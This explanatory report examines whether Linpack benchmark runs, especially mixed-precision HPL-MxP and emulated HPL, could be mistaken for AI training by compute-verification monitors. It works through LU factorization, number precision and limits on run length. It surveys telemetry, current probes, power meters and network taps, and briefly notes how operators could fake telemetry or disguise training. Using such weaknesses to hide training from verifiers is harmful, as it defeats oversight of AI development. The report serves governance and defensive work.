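# Linpack benchmark runs as false positives in the detection of AI training

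## Why might a Linpack benchmark run be mistaken for AI training?

Linpack benchmarks time how fast a supercomputer solves a very large system of linear equations. The best known, High-Performance Linpack (HPL), is used to rank the Top500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. A newer version, HPL-MxP, does most of its arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers and then corrects the answer. HPL-MxP spends nearly all its time multiplying matrices, as does a large neural network in training, and both can run on the same chips. A detector monitoring a data center for AI training could therefore label a benchmark run as training, which would be a false positive. No published study appears to have tested a training detector on a full Linpack run across many machines, so part of the comparison relies on calculation.

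### Why anyone needs to detect training

Some rules on AI depend on how much computation goes into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of real numbers. The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that such thresholds rely on figures reported by the developers themselves, and that the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical means of checking them.

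Proposals for international agreements go further, since rival states are unlikely to trust each other's claims. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Monitors would first determine whether chips are training new models or running existing ones (inference). The treaty would also ban keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Almost every supercomputer that gets its speed from AI chips would exceed that limit, even if nobody trains models on it.

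Such checks also matter for milder proposals. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants AI companies to report regularly how they use their computing power and outside auditors to verify the reports. Lifland argues that even a rule that only requires approval before a training run needs some assurance that no data center is training without approval.

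Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two kinds of verification, and a Linpack run could cause problems for both. Inference-only verification would show that chips do nothing except run permitted models, which could support a pause on training, but a benchmark run is not the work of any permitted model. Training verification would let some training continue within agreed limits, and an inspector who mistook the benchmark for training might count its operations against the operator's allowance.

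A mistaken flag burdens both the operator and the verifier, the outside party that checks compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists how a verifier could respond to an ambiguous finding, starting with the least burdensome option. It could ask for clarification, concentrate its inspections on the suspect site, or demand more information than the agreement normally allows, perhaps eventually including the operator's code. In an extreme case, it could demand that clusters shut down while it investigates. If the flag were mistaken, these demands would make an honest operator reveal confidential information or leave machines idle.

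False alarms take up inspectors' time and make the verifier's alarms less useful. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor fitted to the current that one chip drew while generating text, without recordings of the chip at idle. The monitor then spent 99.97% of the idle time in alarm. Adding idle recordings to the data that set the alarm threshold stopped these alarms, but with the higher threshold the monitor also missed all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test. A verifier who loosened a detector to stop benchmarks from triggering it could likewise miss hidden training.

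How many false positives are tolerable depends on who is using the detector. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier that estimates the probability that a workload is training, and the user sets the threshold for flagging it. They expect a regulator looking for covert runs to choose a low threshold and accept more false positives. A cloud provider would probably choose a higher one to avoid flagging legitimate customers. The same Linpack run could therefore be flagged at the regulator's threshold but not at the cloud provider's.

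### What happens in one training step

Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, called weights, until the network's outputs improve. The weights are stored in matrices, arranged in many successive layers. A large run repeats one cycle, called a training step, for days or months. Training a transformer, the network design behind current language models, uses the same cycle.

A training step begins with the forward pass, in which a batch of examples enters the network, each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, and the final output is used to calculate an error. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse order to compute the gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change that error. The forward pass needs one matrix multiplication per layer, while the backward pass needs two, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one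 to compute the gradients of the layer's weights. The backward pass therefore takes about twice as many operations, and Rahman and Tajdari regard this as a physical constraint on anyone who tries to hide training.

On a cluster, different groups of chips usually work on different examples, so they must then combine their gradients. They do this through a collective, a communication operation in which a group of chips jointly combine or redistribute data. Finally, a routine called the optimizer updates the weights, changing each one slightly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current of a single Nvidia H200 chip and found that this update does most to make training recognizable. They expect memory speed to limit the update, which would explain why it is electrically quieter than the forward and backward passes.

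Matrix multiplication dominates a training step because the number of operations it needs grows faster with matrix size than the number needed for the other work. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ operations, whereas applying one operation to each number in the result takes n². For n = 8,192, a plausible size in a large model, the multiplication needs about 1.1 trillion operations and a single pass over the result about 67 million, a ratio of 16,384 to one. This calculation slightly overstates the ratio for a real layer, which makes several such passes and seldom has square matrices, but the gap is wide enough that multiplication still dominates. Programmers call the operation GEMM, for general matrix-matrix multiplication, and chip designers have put a great deal of effort into making it fast.

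### Short numbers, tensor cores and the two benchmarks

Much of that effort has gone into computing with shorter numbers. A computer stores a real number in a fixed number of bits. With 64 bits it keeps about 16 significant decimal digits, with 32 bits about seven, and with 16 bits two or three. Most simulations in physics or chemistry need 64-bit accuracy, while neural networks train well with much less. Shorter numbers take up less memory and need smaller circuits, so a chip can process more of them per second.

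Accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that do most of the arithmetic in an AI cluster or supercomputer, contain special units for multiplying small matrices. Nvidia calls these units tensor cores. They work fastest in low-precision formats, and commonly multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the products in 32 bits, which limits the loss of accuracy. Demand for AI has pushed chip design so far toward low precision that 64-bit performance fell when Nvidia moved from its Hopper generation of chips to Blackwell, as *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025) notes.

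HPL solves a dense system of n equations in n unknowns entirely in 64-bit arithmetic. HPL-MxP, formerly HPL-AI, must reach the same final accuracy, but it may factorize the matrix (the expensive part of the solution) in 16-bit arithmetic and correct the answer afterwards. Both benchmarks calculate the score as about ⅔n³ operations divided by the time taken, and HPL-MxP can score much higher. Dongarra and Luszczek report that Japan's Fugaku, a supercomputer without accelerators, reached slightly over 0.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on HPL and 10¹⁸ on HPL-MxP. Machines with GPUs have since come close to 10¹⁹ on HPL-MxP.

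HPL-MxP resembles AI workloads by design. Dongarra and Luszczek present it as a common test for scientific computing and AI hardware, and it uses the tensor cores that AI made worthwhile. Plain HPL resembles training less closely because, although matrix multiplication (GEMM) dominates it too, it uses 64-bit arithmetic, which hardly anyone uses to train a neural network.

From the outside, an HPL-MxP run on a large machine looks much like a large training run. One job occupies thousands of accelerators at once, whereas many users ordinarily share a scientific supercomputer. A well-tuned run keeps the tensor cores close to their practical limit for long stretches, so the chips draw high power. Both kinds of job also fill the memory. Linpack operators have reason to choose the largest matrix that fits, because doubling the matrix's width and height quadruples the memory it needs but multiplies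 the arithmetic by eight, so the slower supporting work becomes a smaller share of the run and the score improves. A training run fills the memory with weights, gradients, optimizer state and the intermediate results of the forward pass. Both jobs also spread a single problem over all the nodes (the servers that hold the accelerators), which have to keep exchanging data until it is finished.

### Where a monitor can sit

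How much a Linpack run looks like AI training depends on what the monitor can measure. The closest view comes from telemetry, readings taken on the chip itself. Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory in use, clock speeds and the share of time the chip is busy. Collecting telemetry does not slow the chip or expose the operator's code and data. But Gargiulo and Kulp stress that the operator controls the software that takes the readings, so a dishonest operator could invent the values or replay old ones.

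A current probe avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped one around a single GPU's power cables and took ten million samples a second. The verifier can own the probe, which has far finer time resolution than the counters but measures only current. It also requires physical access to the hardware, and a probe on one GPU cannot show how many others are working on the same job.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a whole-facility power meter that takes at least two readings a second and searched its output for the rhythm of training steps. In their model, training runs at 0.5 to 1.5 steps per second, with high power during the forward and backward passes and lower power while the chips exchange gradients. The meter measures only the combined power of everything behind it. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that the method detects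 a periodic schedule and cannot establish that the computation is training. A loop of non-AI computation with a similar cycle is one of their examples of a load that could cause a false positive.

The remaining place to monitor is the network. Baker and colleagues describe taps, devices that would log a random sample of the data passing between servers or even between individual chips. A tap could reveal what the chips send each other and in what order, which power readings don't show directly. Covering all the traffic would require redesigning proprietary hardware next to the chips, and the verifier would need either unencrypted data or the key.

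### Which signs of training a benchmark also shows

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a monitor might be able to identify frontier training by the number of accelerators, steady throughput at peak level, and communication patterns within nodes that reflect how developers split a model across chips.

A full-machine HPL-MxP run meets the first of these outright, because a benchmark meant to measure a whole machine has to use all of it. Chip count reflects the size of a job, not its content. The run also meets the second for much of its length, until the work begins to run out towards the end. Communication is less clear, because it depends on what the monitor can detect. A monitor that registers only heavy, regular traffic among all the nodes would find it in both workloads. One that can tell which chips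 exchange data, and how much, has a better chance of separating them, because Linpack divides a matrix among the chips and training divides a model and its examples.

Other proposed signs are no more reliable. Ansari mentions a suggestion from RAND, a US research organization, to look at the ratio of multiply-and-add operations to all instructions. This ratio is high in AI work, but it should also be high in any program that consists mostly of GEMM, such as Linpack. O'Gara and colleagues count the layout of the cluster as a useful clue, but it doesn't help when someone runs the benchmark on an AI cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could move non-AI work to ordinary processors, but a benchmark meant to measure the accelerators has to run on them.

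None of this proves that a working detector would misclassify Linpack as training. O'Gara and colleagues offer their indicators as candidates and leave open which ones are best. As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no published study that gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. Kimpson and colleagues have since used a false-alarm rate of 1%, but they set it using simulated inference, which resembles Linpack much less than training does.

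Recognizing a genuine benchmark that happens to look like training is a different problem from detecting disguised training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise, including training runs made to resemble Fourier transforms or cryptocurrency mining. A verifier facing such disguises cannot trust any feature that the operator could feasibly imitate. The operator of a genuine benchmark has no reason to alter the signal and can announce the run beforehand, so even an easily faked feature, such as the length of the run, is useful evidence. From here on, this report considers only how to recognize genuine benchmarks, not how to detect training runs disguised as Linpack.

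## How does a mixed-precision Linpack run work?

A Linpack benchmark solves the system Ax = b, where A is an n-by-n matrix of known coefficients, b is a list of n known numbers, and x is the list of n unknowns. The program starts with an LU factorization, which factors A into a lower-triangular matrix L, with only zeros above its diagonal, and an upper-triangular matrix U, with only zeros below its diagonal. It then uses these factors to find the unknowns one by one through substitution, which takes very little time compared with the factorization. Both HPL and HPL-MxP follow this plan.

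The equations 3x + y = 4 and x + 3y = 4 illustrate the factorization. Subtracting one third of the first equation from the second eliminates x and leaves (8/3)y = 8/3, so y = 1, and the first equation then gives x = 1. U contains the coefficients that remain after the elimination, with 3 and 1 in its first row and 0 and 8/3 in its second. L has ones on its diagonal and the multiplier, 1/3, below it. A larger system needs the same elimination for every column.

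### Factorizing the matrix panel by panel

Working through the columns one at a time would leave a modern chip mostly waiting for memory, because each elimination changes nearly every number in the remaining matrix but performs only one multiplication and one subtraction on each. Linpack programs therefore group the columns into panels of NB columns and update the rest of the matrix only after a whole panel is ready. The chip can then make those updates in one large matrix multiplication (GEMM), which reuses each number many times after fetching it.

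*HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) gives the settings for two runs that used most of Aurora, an Intel-based supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in the US. The panels were 384 columns wide for HPL and 1,536 for HPL-MxP.

Each step begins with elimination within the panel's NB columns, which yields those columns of L and a small triangular corner of U. The program then computes the matching block row, the NB rows of U to the right of that corner. It does this with a triangular solve, a substitution much like the one that later produces the unknowns.

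To finish the step, the program updates the trailing matrix, A₂₂, which is everything below the block row and to the right of the panel. It replaces A₂₂ with A₂₂ − L₂₁U₁₂, where L₂₁ is the part of the panel below the corner and U₁₂ is the block row. The next step repeats the process on the updated A₂₂, which has NB fewer rows and columns than the matrix the previous step started with.

The update accounts for nearly all of the operations in the factorization. When the trailing matrix has m rows, the update takes NB multiplications and NB additions or subtractions for each of its m² entries, or 2m²NB operations. As m falls from n to zero over the run, these add up to about ⅔n³. The panel factorizations and triangular solves together take about n²NB operations, so their share of the total is roughly 1.5 × NB/n. For a matrix ten panels wide, that would be 15%. The HPL-MxP run on Aurora had 57,693,696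 unknowns and therefore 37,561 panels, for which the same formula gives 0.004%.

The other phases account for a larger share of the run time than of the operations. In a simplified model that Goto and colleagues use, the time for the update is proportional to the square of the trailing matrix's width, while the time for factorizing a panel and moving data between nodes is proportional to the width. When the width halves, the update takes a quarter of the time and the other phases take half. Goto and colleagues also measured this shift in large HPL runs on Aurora, where multiplication dominated the early steps and communication dominated later, as the trailing matrix shrank.

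A Linpack run does most of its work early. After half the panels are factored, the remaining matrix is half as wide as the original and takes one eighth of the total operations to factor. After nine tenths of the panels, only a thousandth of the operations remain. The work in training does not shrink this way, because each training step repeats multiplications of roughly the same sizes.

Linpack programs use two techniques to keep thousands of accelerators busy as the matrix shrinks. First, they split the matrix into small blocks and distribute them in a repeating two-dimensional pattern, so that every process (a running copy of the program) holds blocks from all over the matrix. If each process held a single region, those with the upper-left part would run out of work early. For HPL-MxP, Aurora ran 19,000 processes in a grid of 152 by 125, and each process managed three accelerators. Second,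 the programs use look-ahead, which means they start factorizing the next panel while the accelerators are still busy with the current update.

### Shorter numbers and no row swaps

HPL-MxP lets programmers choose a different precision for each part of the step. In one example from its *Rules*, the panel factorization and the triangular solve use 32-bit arithmetic, while the update multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds the products in 32 bits. Because the update accounts for nearly all the operations, almost the entire factorization can run on tensor cores.

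The 32-bit totals are necessary because each entry of the update is a sum of NB products, 1,536 of them on Aurora. Just above 2,048, FP16, the standard 16-bit format, can represent only every second whole number, so a running total that reached 2,048 would stay there however many ones the chip added. In 32-bit arithmetic, a total would get stuck this way only at about 16.8 million.

Aurora's version stores the matrix in BF16, another 16-bit format, which keeps fewer digits than FP16 but covers the much wider range of 32-bit numbers. Each number takes a quarter of the space it takes in HPL. Goto and colleagues used the saved space to double the width of the matrix, from 28.8 million columns to 57.7 million. By calculation, both matrices occupy about 6.6 petabytes, but the wider one needs eight times as many operations.

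HPL-MxP also drops a safeguard against rounding errors. Elimination divides by the entry on the diagonal, the pivot, and a very small pivot produces very large multipliers. If the coefficient 3 in the first equation of the example were 0.001, the multiplier would be 1,000 instead of 1/3, and a rounding error in the first row would enter the second row a thousand times larger. HPL prevents this by partial pivoting. Before each elimination, it searches the column for the largest available entry and swaps that entry's row into the pivot position. On a cluster, the rows are often stored on different nodes, so both the search and the swap require messages between nodes.

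HPL-MxP can skip these swaps because it generates a matrix that does not need them. In the 2024 version of the rules, each diagonal entry equals the sum of the magnitudes of all the other entries in its row, so no pivot is small compared with the rest of its row during elimination. Dongarra and Luszczek now recommend a less extreme matrix and, based on their analysis, favour a diagonal that grows with √n. They accept a diagonal that grows in proportion to n for debugging but not for official results, because the other entries can then vanish in low precision and the solution can be predicted without doing much of the computation.

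Removing the large diagonal would not work either. Dongarra and Luszczek factorized random matrices with up to 46,340 rows in 64-bit arithmetic, without row swaps or a strengthened diagonal. The errors were 100 to 1,000 times larger than with ordinary pivoting in the better cases, and up to 100,000 times larger in the worst.

### Recovering the lost digits

Factors in 16-bit precision give only a rough solution. The two equations from the start of this section show how a program can improve it. Suppose the program keeps two significant digits in the factors. The multiplier 1/3 becomes 0.33, and the remaining coefficient in the second row, 3 − 0.33 = 2.67, becomes 2.7. The program then substitutes in full precision, so the right-hand side of the second equation becomes 4 − 0.33 × 4 = 2.68. This gives y = 2.68/2.7 ≈ 0.9926 and x = (4 − 0.9926)/3 ≈ 1.0025. The larger error, in y, is about 0.007.

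A program can measure how far off an approximate solution is without knowing the exact one. With these values, the left-hand side of the first equation comes to 4, as it should, but that of the second comes to 3.9802, which is 0.0198 too low. These shortfalls, (0, 0.0198), make up the residual, b − Ax. The program then solves the system again with the same rough factors, using the residual in place of b, and gets a correction of about −0.0024 for x and +0.0073 for y. Adding the correction gives x ≈ 1.00003 and y ≈ 0.99991, which reduces the largest error to about 0.0001.

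This method is called iterative refinement. In this example, each further round would divide the error by 81 again, even though the factors never become more accurate. But the program has to calculate the residual from the original coefficients in high precision, because in two-digit arithmetic 3.9802 would round to 4.0 and the shortfall would disappear.

Simple refinement can stall or diverge if the matrix is ill-conditioned, meaning that small changes in the coefficients cause large changes in the solution. Dongarra and Luszczek recommend a more robust method called GMRES (generalized minimal residual). Simple refinement calculates one correction at a time and adds it unchanged, whereas GMRES keeps the directions of its earlier corrections and, at every iteration, calculates the combination of them that leaves the smallest residual.

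HPL-MxP runs GMRES in 64-bit arithmetic and uses the low-precision L and U factors as a preconditioner, an approximate solver that turns each residual into a useful correction. Dongarra and Luszczek expect GMRES to need only a handful of iterations with a preconditioner, and note that it took more than 700 on the larger test matrices without one. A run that needs more than 50 iterations is invalid, so entrants must produce usable factors and cannot skip the computationally intensive factorization and rely on GMRES alone.

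Refinement involves little arithmetic. Each iteration multiplies A by a list of n numbers and substitutes through L and U, which takes about 4n² operations. For Aurora's matrix, even 50 iterations would take only about 0.0005% as many operations as the factorization. Refinement can still take noticeable time because all the nodes have to synchronize repeatedly.

Finally, the solution has to pass the same error test as in HPL:

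‖Ax − b‖ / (‖A‖‖x‖ + ‖b‖) / (nε) < 16

Here ‖A‖ is the largest sum of magnitudes in any row of A, and the other double bars mean the largest magnitude in a list. The first division compares the residual with the size of the numbers in the equations. The second compares the result with n times ε, where ε = 2⁻⁵³ is the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic, so the test allows proportionally more accumulated error in larger systems. In the two-equation example, the value is still about 1.4 × 10¹¹ after one correction, and the solution would pass after seven corrections.

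### What the score measures

The score is ⅔n³ + (3/2)n² divided by the total time for any rescaling of the matrix, the factorization and the refinement. The numerator is the operation count of an ordinary 64-bit solution and depends only on n. A 16-bit multiplication therefore counts as much as a 64-bit one, and the GMRES iterations add to the time but not to the operation count. For this reason, Dongarra and Luszczek caution that the result is not a rate of floating-point operations in the traditional sense. For Aurora's matrix, the formula gives 1.28 × 10²³ operations, so its score of 11.64 × 10¹⁸ per second implies a run of about three hours.

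A serious weakness of this scoring is that the result depends on which number format the programmers pick. In a large run the factorization takes up almost all the time, so the score is essentially the speed of the tensor cores in that format. Switching the multiplications from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the speed of the tensor cores and would roughly double the score, although the machine would have solved the same problem to the same accuracy. A high score also does not show that a machine is good at the 64-bit work of scientific simulation, because its chips may be much faster in low precision than in high precision.

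The 2024 version of HPL-MxP's rules set no minimum precision. In September 2025, Dongarra and Luszczek specified FP16 as the minimum for the factors. Low precision became a practical problem around November 2025, when 8-bit submissions began to appear, and the rules now require at least 16-bit floating point. An operator therefore can't use the tensor cores' 8-bit modes for the factorization in a ranked run, but still can in a private one.

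The latest scores for the leading machines date from June 2026. IT-Online lists the HPL-MxP results, and TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) gives the HPL results for the four largest systems in the table below. TOP500 (2026) reports that the ten leading systems on HPL were still the same in November.

| System | HPL-MxP score (10¹⁸ operations per second) | HPL score (10¹⁸ operations per second) | Ratio |
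|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan (US) | 16.7 | 1.809 | 9.2 |
| Aurora (US) | 11.6 | 1.012 | 11.5 |
| Frontier (US) | 11.4 | 1.353 | 8.4 |
| LineShine (China) | 7.92 | 2.198 | 3.6 |
| CHIE-4 (Japan) | 3.3 | 0.135 | 24.4 |

LineShine ranks first on HPL but fourth on HPL-MxP. It has no accelerators, so it gains much less from low-precision arithmetic than the three American machines ahead of it.

CHIE-4 has by far the highest ratio. SoftBank (2025), its owner, describes it as an AI computing platform with more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The chips' relatively weak 64-bit performance lowers the HPL score, which raises the ratio. CHIE-4 is more relevant to detecting training than its score suggests, because it is the kind of AI cluster a verifier would want to monitor and SoftBank has run HPL-MxP on it.

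### Why ordinary HPL may move to the same units

Plain HPL uses 64-bit arithmetic, which sets it apart from training. That difference may soon disappear, because programmers have found ways to build a 64-bit matrix multiplication from many low-precision ones. This is called emulation, and the leading method is the Ozaki scheme.

The original scheme cuts long numbers into short pieces, as in multiplication on paper. Suppose a device can multiply only two-digit numbers and has to find 1,234 × 5,678. It can split 1,234 into 12 and 34, split 5,678 into 56 and 78, and compute the four products 12 × 56, 12 × 78, 34 × 56 and 34 × 78. Adding these, each followed by the right number of zeros, gives the exact answer, 7,006,652.

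The Ozaki scheme does the same with whole matrices, splitting them into integer pieces that integer tensor cores can multiply without rounding error. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, which can be split into eight pieces of up to seven digits each. Multiplying every piece of one matrix by every piece of the other would take 64 matrix multiplications, though a program can skip those whose products are too small to affect the result. Emulation therefore saves time only on chips whose low-precision units are many times faster than their 64-bit units, as on recent AI chips.

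A newer version, Ozaki-II, needs fewer multiplications because it works with remainders. To find 12 × 34, for example, a program can divide both numbers by 7, 11 and 13 and keep only the remainders. These are 5, 1 and 12 for the first number and 6, 1 and 8 for the second. Multiplying them in pairs and dividing each product by the same divisor as before leaves remainders of 2, 1 and 5. The correct product, 408, is the only whole number from 0 to 1,000 that leaves those remainders. The number of multiplications in Ozaki-II grows in proportion to the number of divisors, whereas in the original scheme it grows with the square of the number of pieces.

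Emulation can also work without integer units. Nvidia has cut the speed of 8-bit integer arithmetic in newer chips, but their tensor cores still process FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, at full speed. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026) adapts the method to FP8. Nvidia has also built Ozaki emulation into cuBLAS, its standard library for matrix arithmetic. TechBriefly (2026) reports an emulated 64-bit speed of 200 × 10¹² operations per second for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

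HPL suits emulation unusually well. According to TechBriefly, Malaya of AMD, Nvidia's main rival in accelerators, considers emulation effective on well-conditioned problems like HPL but expects it to break down on less well-conditioned ones, such as combustion and materials science codes. AMD has a commercial interest in arguing against emulation, which makes Malaya's concession about HPL more credible. Malaya also said the Ozaki scheme needs about twice the usual memory. If that applied to a full HPL run, the operator would have to choose a smaller matrix.

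Unlike HPL-MxP, an emulated HPL run would keep 64-bit accuracy throughout, so it would need row swaps but no refinement. It would also perform many times more low-precision operations than the ⅔n³ in the official count, because each 64-bit multiplication becomes several low-precision ones. But a verifier who could see only which units were active would find the tensor cores busy with low-precision GEMM, as in training.

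As of late 2026, TOP500's submission rules for that year's lists required LU factorization with partial pivoting and about ⅔n³ double-precision operations. They excluded computing a solution in low precision and then refining it, so HPL-MxP runs did not qualify. They also excluded emulating floating-point arithmetic in software with integer arithmetic, which ruled out the original Ozaki scheme.

It is less clear whether the rules exclude the FP8 version, because they mention only integer arithmetic, but the requirement for double-precision operations suggests that the organizers would reject it too. The rules apply only to operators who want a place on the list. Someone who runs HPL to test a new cluster can use emulation freely, so a monitor could encounter such runs even if Top500 never accepts one.

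## How long can one run last, and how much computation can it contain?

A Linpack run ends once it has solved its system of equations, and memory limits how large that system can be. The program has to keep the whole matrix in memory, because the factors L and U gradually replace the original entries and the final substitution needs all of them. Training has no such limit, because a developer can feed new examples through the same network for months without needing more memory. A training run can therefore contain as many operations as the developer has time and money for.

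Even the largest Linpack runs therefore last hours, while the largest training runs last weeks or months. How much this difference helps a verifier depends on the cluster's size and the compute threshold.

### The limit set by memory

Suppose a cluster has C chips, each with M bytes of memory for the matrix, and the program stores each entry in s bytes. The matrix has n² entries, so n can be at most √(CM/s). The factorization takes about ⅔n³ operations, which gives an upper limit for the whole run:

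operations = ⅔ × (CM/s)^(3/2)

If each chip sustains R operations per second, the cluster performs CR operations per second. Dividing the number of operations by this speed gives the run time:

run time = ⅔ × (M/s)^(3/2) × √C / R

Adding chips allows a larger matrix but also speeds up the work, so the run time grows only with the square root of the number of chips. A cluster with 100 times as many chips can do 1,000 times as many operations in a run that takes only ten times as long.

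For example, a cluster of 100,000 chips with 80 GB of memory each, as on a standard Nvidia H100, could hold a 7.2-petabyte matrix in 90% of its memory. With 2 bytes per entry, an HPL-MxP run could have 60 million unknowns and would take 1.44 × 10²³ operations. At 400 × 10¹² operations per second per chip, it would last one hour. An HPL run needs 8 bytes per entry, so it could have only 30 million unknowns and would take 1.8 × 10²² operations. At 45 × 10¹² operations per second per chip, it would last 67 minutes.

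Published scores suggest that these speeds are realistic. Lockwood's reference page *El Capitan* lists 44,544 accelerators in that supercomputer, so the machine's HPL-MxP score works out at 375 × 10¹² operations per second per accelerator. The same calculation for Aurora gives 204 × 10¹². For HPL, Lockwood estimates 36 to 43 × 10¹² operations per second for an H100, based on the June 2024 Top500 list, so the example's figure of 45 × 10¹² is slightly too high. At 36 × 10¹², the HPL run would take 83 minutes.

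The result depends more on the storage format. An HPL-MxP program could keep the matrix in 32-bit numbers and convert them to 16 bits only for the multiplications. With 4 bytes per entry, the example cluster could hold a matrix with 42 million columns, and the run would take 5.1 × 10²² operations and 21 minutes at the same speed. With 2 bytes, the operation count and run time would both be 2.8 times as large. Even the 2-byte case assumes that the program recalculates the original coefficients during refinement, because a separate 64-bit copy of the matrix would take four times as much space as the 16-bit factors.

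### How long real runs take

The TOP500 list includes the matrix size and score of submitted runs, and Lockwood points out that these are enough to calculate how long a run took. The table does this for Frontier, Frontier TDS (a small test system with the same type of chip) and LineShine, using data from their TOP500 pages. The Aurora rows use matrix sizes and scores from Goto and colleagues. El Capitan's matrix size is calculated from the run time of 6,306 seconds that Lockwood gives for its first HPL result, in November 2024.

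| Run | Unknowns (millions) | Operations | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier TDS, HPL | 2.9 | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 14 minutes |
| El Capitan, HPL (2024) | 25.4 | 1.1 × 10²² | 1.8 hours |
| Frontier, HPL | 24.8 | 1.0 × 10²² | 2.1 hours |
| Aurora, HPL | 28.8 | 1.6 × 10²² | 4.4 hours |
| LineShine, HPL | 37.6 | 3.6 × 10²² | 4.5 hours |
| Aurora, HPL-MxP | 57.7 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 3.1 hours |

Lockwood also lists a run time of 16,181 seconds for LineShine, which matches the calculated value to the second. The match is only weak evidence that the calculation is right, since Lockwood probably used the same formula. But Goto and colleagues confirm from experience that the large runs on Aurora lasted hours.

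El Capitan is a better test of the memory limit. Its 11,136 nodes have 512 GB of memory each, or 5.7 petabytes in total, and the matrix would have taken up 5.2 petabytes, or 91%. If the matrix fills 90% of memory, as the example assumes, the formula gives a run of 6,217 seconds, 1.4% shorter than the listed time.

The square-root rule is less exact. Frontier has 75 times as many cores as its test system, so the rule predicts that its run should last 8.7 times as long. It lasted 9.1 times as long, mainly because each core was about 6% slower in the larger run. Aurora's runs cover a wider range. Goto and colleagues measured HPL on a single node with 307,968 unknowns, which works out to 2.3 minutes. The run on 9,234 nodes took 112 times as long, compared with the 96 times that the rule predicts.

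The rule is least accurate for El Capitan's type of processor. A small Hewlett Packard Enterprise machine on the TOP500 list has 512 of these processors, judging by its core count, and took nine minutes to run HPL. El Capitan has 87 times as many, so the rule predicts a run 9.3 times as long, but the actual run was 11.7 times as long. The rule assumes that each chip stays equally fast as the machine grows. Lockwood has found that HPL speed grows in proportion to the number of nodes on fat tree networks, which are common, but El Capitan uses a different type of network. A verifier who extrapolates from a small cluster should therefore allow for a run perhaps a quarter longer than the rule predicts.

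### What can make a run longer or larger

The limit on operations is firmer than the limit on time. A badly tuned program running at half speed takes twice as long but still performs ⅔n³ operations. Operators also sometimes have good reason to choose a smaller matrix. Goto and colleagues warn that on a machine with millions of components, a single fault during an hours-long run can end the whole job.

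Ordinary server memory can raise the limit. Accelerators have their own fast memory, but a program can keep the matrix in the slower memory of the processors that control them and send pieces to the accelerators as needed. Goto and colleagues did this for the large HPL runs on Aurora, where the matrix took up about 70% of the 9.5 petabytes of ordinary memory on the nodes they used. LineShine, which has no accelerators, went further, with a matrix that was, by calculation, almost eight times the size of its fast memory. Each of its nodes has 64 GB of fast memory and 512 GB of slower memory, according to Lockwood.

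An AI cluster could do the same. If the servers in the example had three times as much ordinary memory as accelerator memory and the program filled both, the matrix would be twice as wide. The HPL-MxP run would then take 1.15 × 10²⁴ operations and last at least eight hours, or longer if the accelerators had to wait for data. A verifier who wants a safe upper limit should therefore count all the memory in the servers, although this makes the limit much looser.

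Newer accelerators also have more memory of their own. Nvidia's B200 has 192 GB, 2.4 times as much as the H100 in the example. SoftBank's CHIE-4, with slightly more than 4,000 Blackwell chips, scored at most about 825 × 10¹² operations per second per chip on HPL-MxP. If 100,000 B200s ran at that speed and stored each matrix entry in 2 bytes, a run that filled 90% of their memory would take 5.4 × 10²³ operations and last 1.8 hours. With 4,000 chips, it would take 4.3 × 10²¹ operations and last 22 minutes.

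An emulated HPL run can contain far more operations than its official count. The original Ozaki scheme can need 64 low-precision matrix multiplications for each one it emulates. At that rate, the example's HPL run would contain 1.15 × 10²⁴ low-precision operations, although its official count would still be 1.8 × 10²². A monitor that estimates computation from tensor-core activity could overestimate the official count many times over, even with a smaller matrix and some multiplications skipped.

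### Comparison with regulatory thresholds

Whether one run matters to a regulator depends on the threshold. The next table compares the example's HPL-MxP run, which takes 1.44 × 10²³ operations, with five thresholds. The run lasts an hour, so the last column also gives the number of hours the same cluster would need to reach each threshold by training at the same speed.

| Threshold (operations) | Where it applies | Equivalent number of HPL-MxP runs |
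|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues | 0.07 |
| 10²³ | EU guideline for general-purpose models | 0.7 |
| 10²⁴ | Ban in the same draft treaty | 7 |
| 10²⁵ | EU presumption of systemic risk | 69 |
| 10²⁶ | Revoked US reporting rule | 694 |

At the top of this range, nobody could mistake the size of one benchmark run for that of a regulated training run. A single HPL-MxP run of 10²⁶ operations would need a matrix with 531 million columns, which takes up about 565 petabytes at 2 bytes per entry. The matrix would fill 90% of the memory of nearly eight million 80 GB chips, and the run would last only about nine hours on those chips. Training with the same number of operations would take 29 days on the example's 100,000 chips.

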